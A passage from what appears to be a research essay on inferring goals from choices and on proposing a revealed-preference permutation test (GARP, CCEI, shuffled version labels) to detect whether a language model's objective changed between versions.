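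How much we can infer about goals depends on what we assume about the planner. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) makes this point about the range of reward functions that would produce the same policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives an example with a chooser that is still learning. If we assume only that the chooser's average loss from not choosing the best action shrinks towards zero, we can infer its favourite action in each situation, but generally nothing about how it ranks the others. If we also assume that it makes a mistake less often when it loses more by it, according to a known formula, we can use the frequency of each mistake to learn about the rest of the ranking.

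Detecting a change of goal should require less information than identifying the goal. The same planner with the same reward function always produces the same policy, so if the policy changes but the planner doesn't, the reward function must have changed. We can conclude this without knowing what the planner or the original goal was. This follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's definitions, so their result is less of an obstacle to detecting a change than to finding out exactly what Ana wants.

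It is hard to know that the planner hasn't changed. Assuming so is often reasonable for a person over a few weeks, but much less reasonable for a language model before and after training, because training is often meant to improve planning. Suppose a model can take 3 points now or wait a round for 5. If it gives the next round half the weight of the present one, waiting is worth 2.5 points, so it takes the 3. If later training raises that weight to 0.9, waiting is worth 4.5 points, so it waits, even though its objective is still to get points.

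In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to estimate language models' goals and planning together. The language models played three games in which individual and shared interests conflict, such as contributing to a public good. The goals in the paper's formula are a player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The formula also allows for models that discount the future, plan only one step ahead, choose imprecisely, repeat their previous action or occasionally lapse.

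The formula that Abels and colleagues fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others, which suggests that something fairly stable carries over between the games. Preferences estimated from a separate set of 15 standard tests did not consistently help to predict those choices. But how much of a model's behaviour the formula attributes to goals depends on assumptions about planning and about how each model expects its partner to behave. If a model cooperates because it expects its partner to return the favour, a formula that leaves out this expectation will attribute the cooperation to concern for others.

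### A better test

A better experiment would control the other causes of failure as far as possible and measure how much inconsistency remains. The steps below are a proposal for such an experiment. Most have precedents, but no published study appears to have combined them to compare versions of a language model.

First, the budgets must cross in the right places. In the spending-share example, the budget lines cross at the bundle with equal amounts of tea and coffee. Tea makes up a third of this bundle's cost in one period and two thirds in the other, so the test missed the change in tea's spending share from 50% to 60%. To detect that change, the budgets must cross at a bundle where tea makes up between 50% and 60% of the cost in both periods.

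Prices of (1.08, 0.92) and (1.12, 0.88) can reveal a change from spending half on tea to spending 60%. With 10 to spend, the budget lines cross at (5, 5), where 54% of the money goes on tea at the first prices and 56% at the second. A chooser who spends half on tea at the first prices buys about (4.63, 5.43). If she later spends 60% on tea at the second prices, she buys about (5.36, 4.55). Each bundle would have cost about 9.97 at the other prices, so the choices violate GARP. But the CCEI is about 0.997, and a little noise could easily produce or hide a violation this small, so budgets like these are useful only if the experimenter can repeat them many times.

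The chooser should face every budget both before and after the change. The test missed the change from 0.8 to 0.2 only because each set of prices appeared in only one period. If both sets appear in both periods, the chooser buys (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) before the change and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) after it, and those purchases contradict each other. Including some budgets with three or more goods would also help catch longer cycles.

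The experimenter should also run the old version twice and compare the two batches. The update can't have caused any contradictions between these batches, so they show how much inconsistency to expect from random variation alone. Each run should start in a new session so the model can't copy its earlier answers.

The role and wording have to be the same for both versions. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that choices or beliefs should agree across roles. If the experimenter uses several wordings, both versions should get each one equally often.

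The simplest way to control for beliefs is to state the relevant facts in the prompt, such as a 50% chance of rain. Where this isn't possible, the experimenter can ask both versions how likely they think each outcome is. Andrews describes a way to check whether such answers are coherent. Suppose a model gives rain and no rain a probability of 60% each. Someone could sell it a bet on each outcome for 0.60, with the winning bet paying 1. The seller would receive 1.20 and pay out 1, making 0.20 whatever the weather. If both versions give the same coherent answers, a change of belief becomes a less likely explanation.

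But a model's stated beliefs may not be the ones that guide its choices. Andrews cites a study by Yamin and colleagues, who asked language models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that those probabilities didn't fully explain the models' decisions. Stating the facts in the prompt has a similar weakness, because a model may not believe them.

### Shuffling the labels

The last step is to test whether the two versions contradict each other more often than chance would explain. The experimenter can shuffle the labels "old" and "new" and compare the real grouping with the random ones, as can be done for a shopper's purchases before and after a suspected date.

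The pooled CCEI is useless for this purpose, because it is the same however we label the choices. We need a measure that depends on which choices are grouped together. With two goods, we can count the pairs of choices that contradict each other and have the same label. If the objective changed, this count should be unusually low for the real labels, because most contradictions will be between an old choice and a new one. The procedure is:

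1. Count the contradictory pairs within each version and add the two counts.
2. For each budget and wording, shuffle the labels among the answers, keeping the number of old and new labels the same.
3. Count again, and repeat for every possible labelling or a large random sample of them.
4. Calculate the share of labellings whose count is at least as low as the real one. This share is the *p*-value.

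Suppose the old version always spends 20% on tea and the new version always spends 80%. Each chooses three times at prices (1, 2) and three times at prices (2, 1). Every old purchase of (2, 4) contradicts every new purchase of (4, 2), so there are nine contradictory pairs between versions and none within either version.

At each set of prices, there are 20 ways to label three of the six answers "old", so the two sets give 20 × 20 = 400 labellings. Only the real labelling and the one that swaps "old" and "new" throughout give a count of 0, so the *p*-value is 2/400, or 0.005. With two answers per version at each set of prices instead of three, it would be 2/36, or about 0.056, just above the usual 5% level.

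Not every increase in noise would look like a change of objective in this test. Suppose the old version always spends half on tea, and the new one varies widely around a half. Any contradictions are then between two of the new version's own choices, so the count within versions is as high as it can be, and the *p*-value is high. For budgets with three or more goods, the average of the two versions' separate CCEIs would be a better measure than a count of pairs, because it also reflects longer cycles. A high average would be evidence of a change.

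The most similar published test is the permutation test by Cherchye and colleagues (*Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2025). Their test is exact for a sample of any size, and shuffling version labels would also be exact if the runs were independent. But their null hypothesis is random choice, while the null hypothesis here would be that the update made no difference. A low *p*-value would show that the version affected the choices, not that either version was rational.

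The hypothesis in *It's complicated*, the study of singles and couples, is closer. The paper tests whether the purchases of both groups are compatible with replacing each partner in a couple with a single person who has the same preferences. The test has to allow for the possibility that people with certain preferences are more likely to find a partner, which would make the two groups differ even if nobody's preferences changed. An experimenter who gives the same questions to two versions of a model doesn't have this problem.

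Researchers could first try the proposed test on models whose objectives they have changed, such as copies of a model retrained to be less averse to risk. The test should distinguish those copies from the original. They could then train another copy only to plan further ahead or do arithmetic more accurately. If the test distinguished that copy from the original just as clearly, a low *p*-value would not be good evidence of a change of objective.
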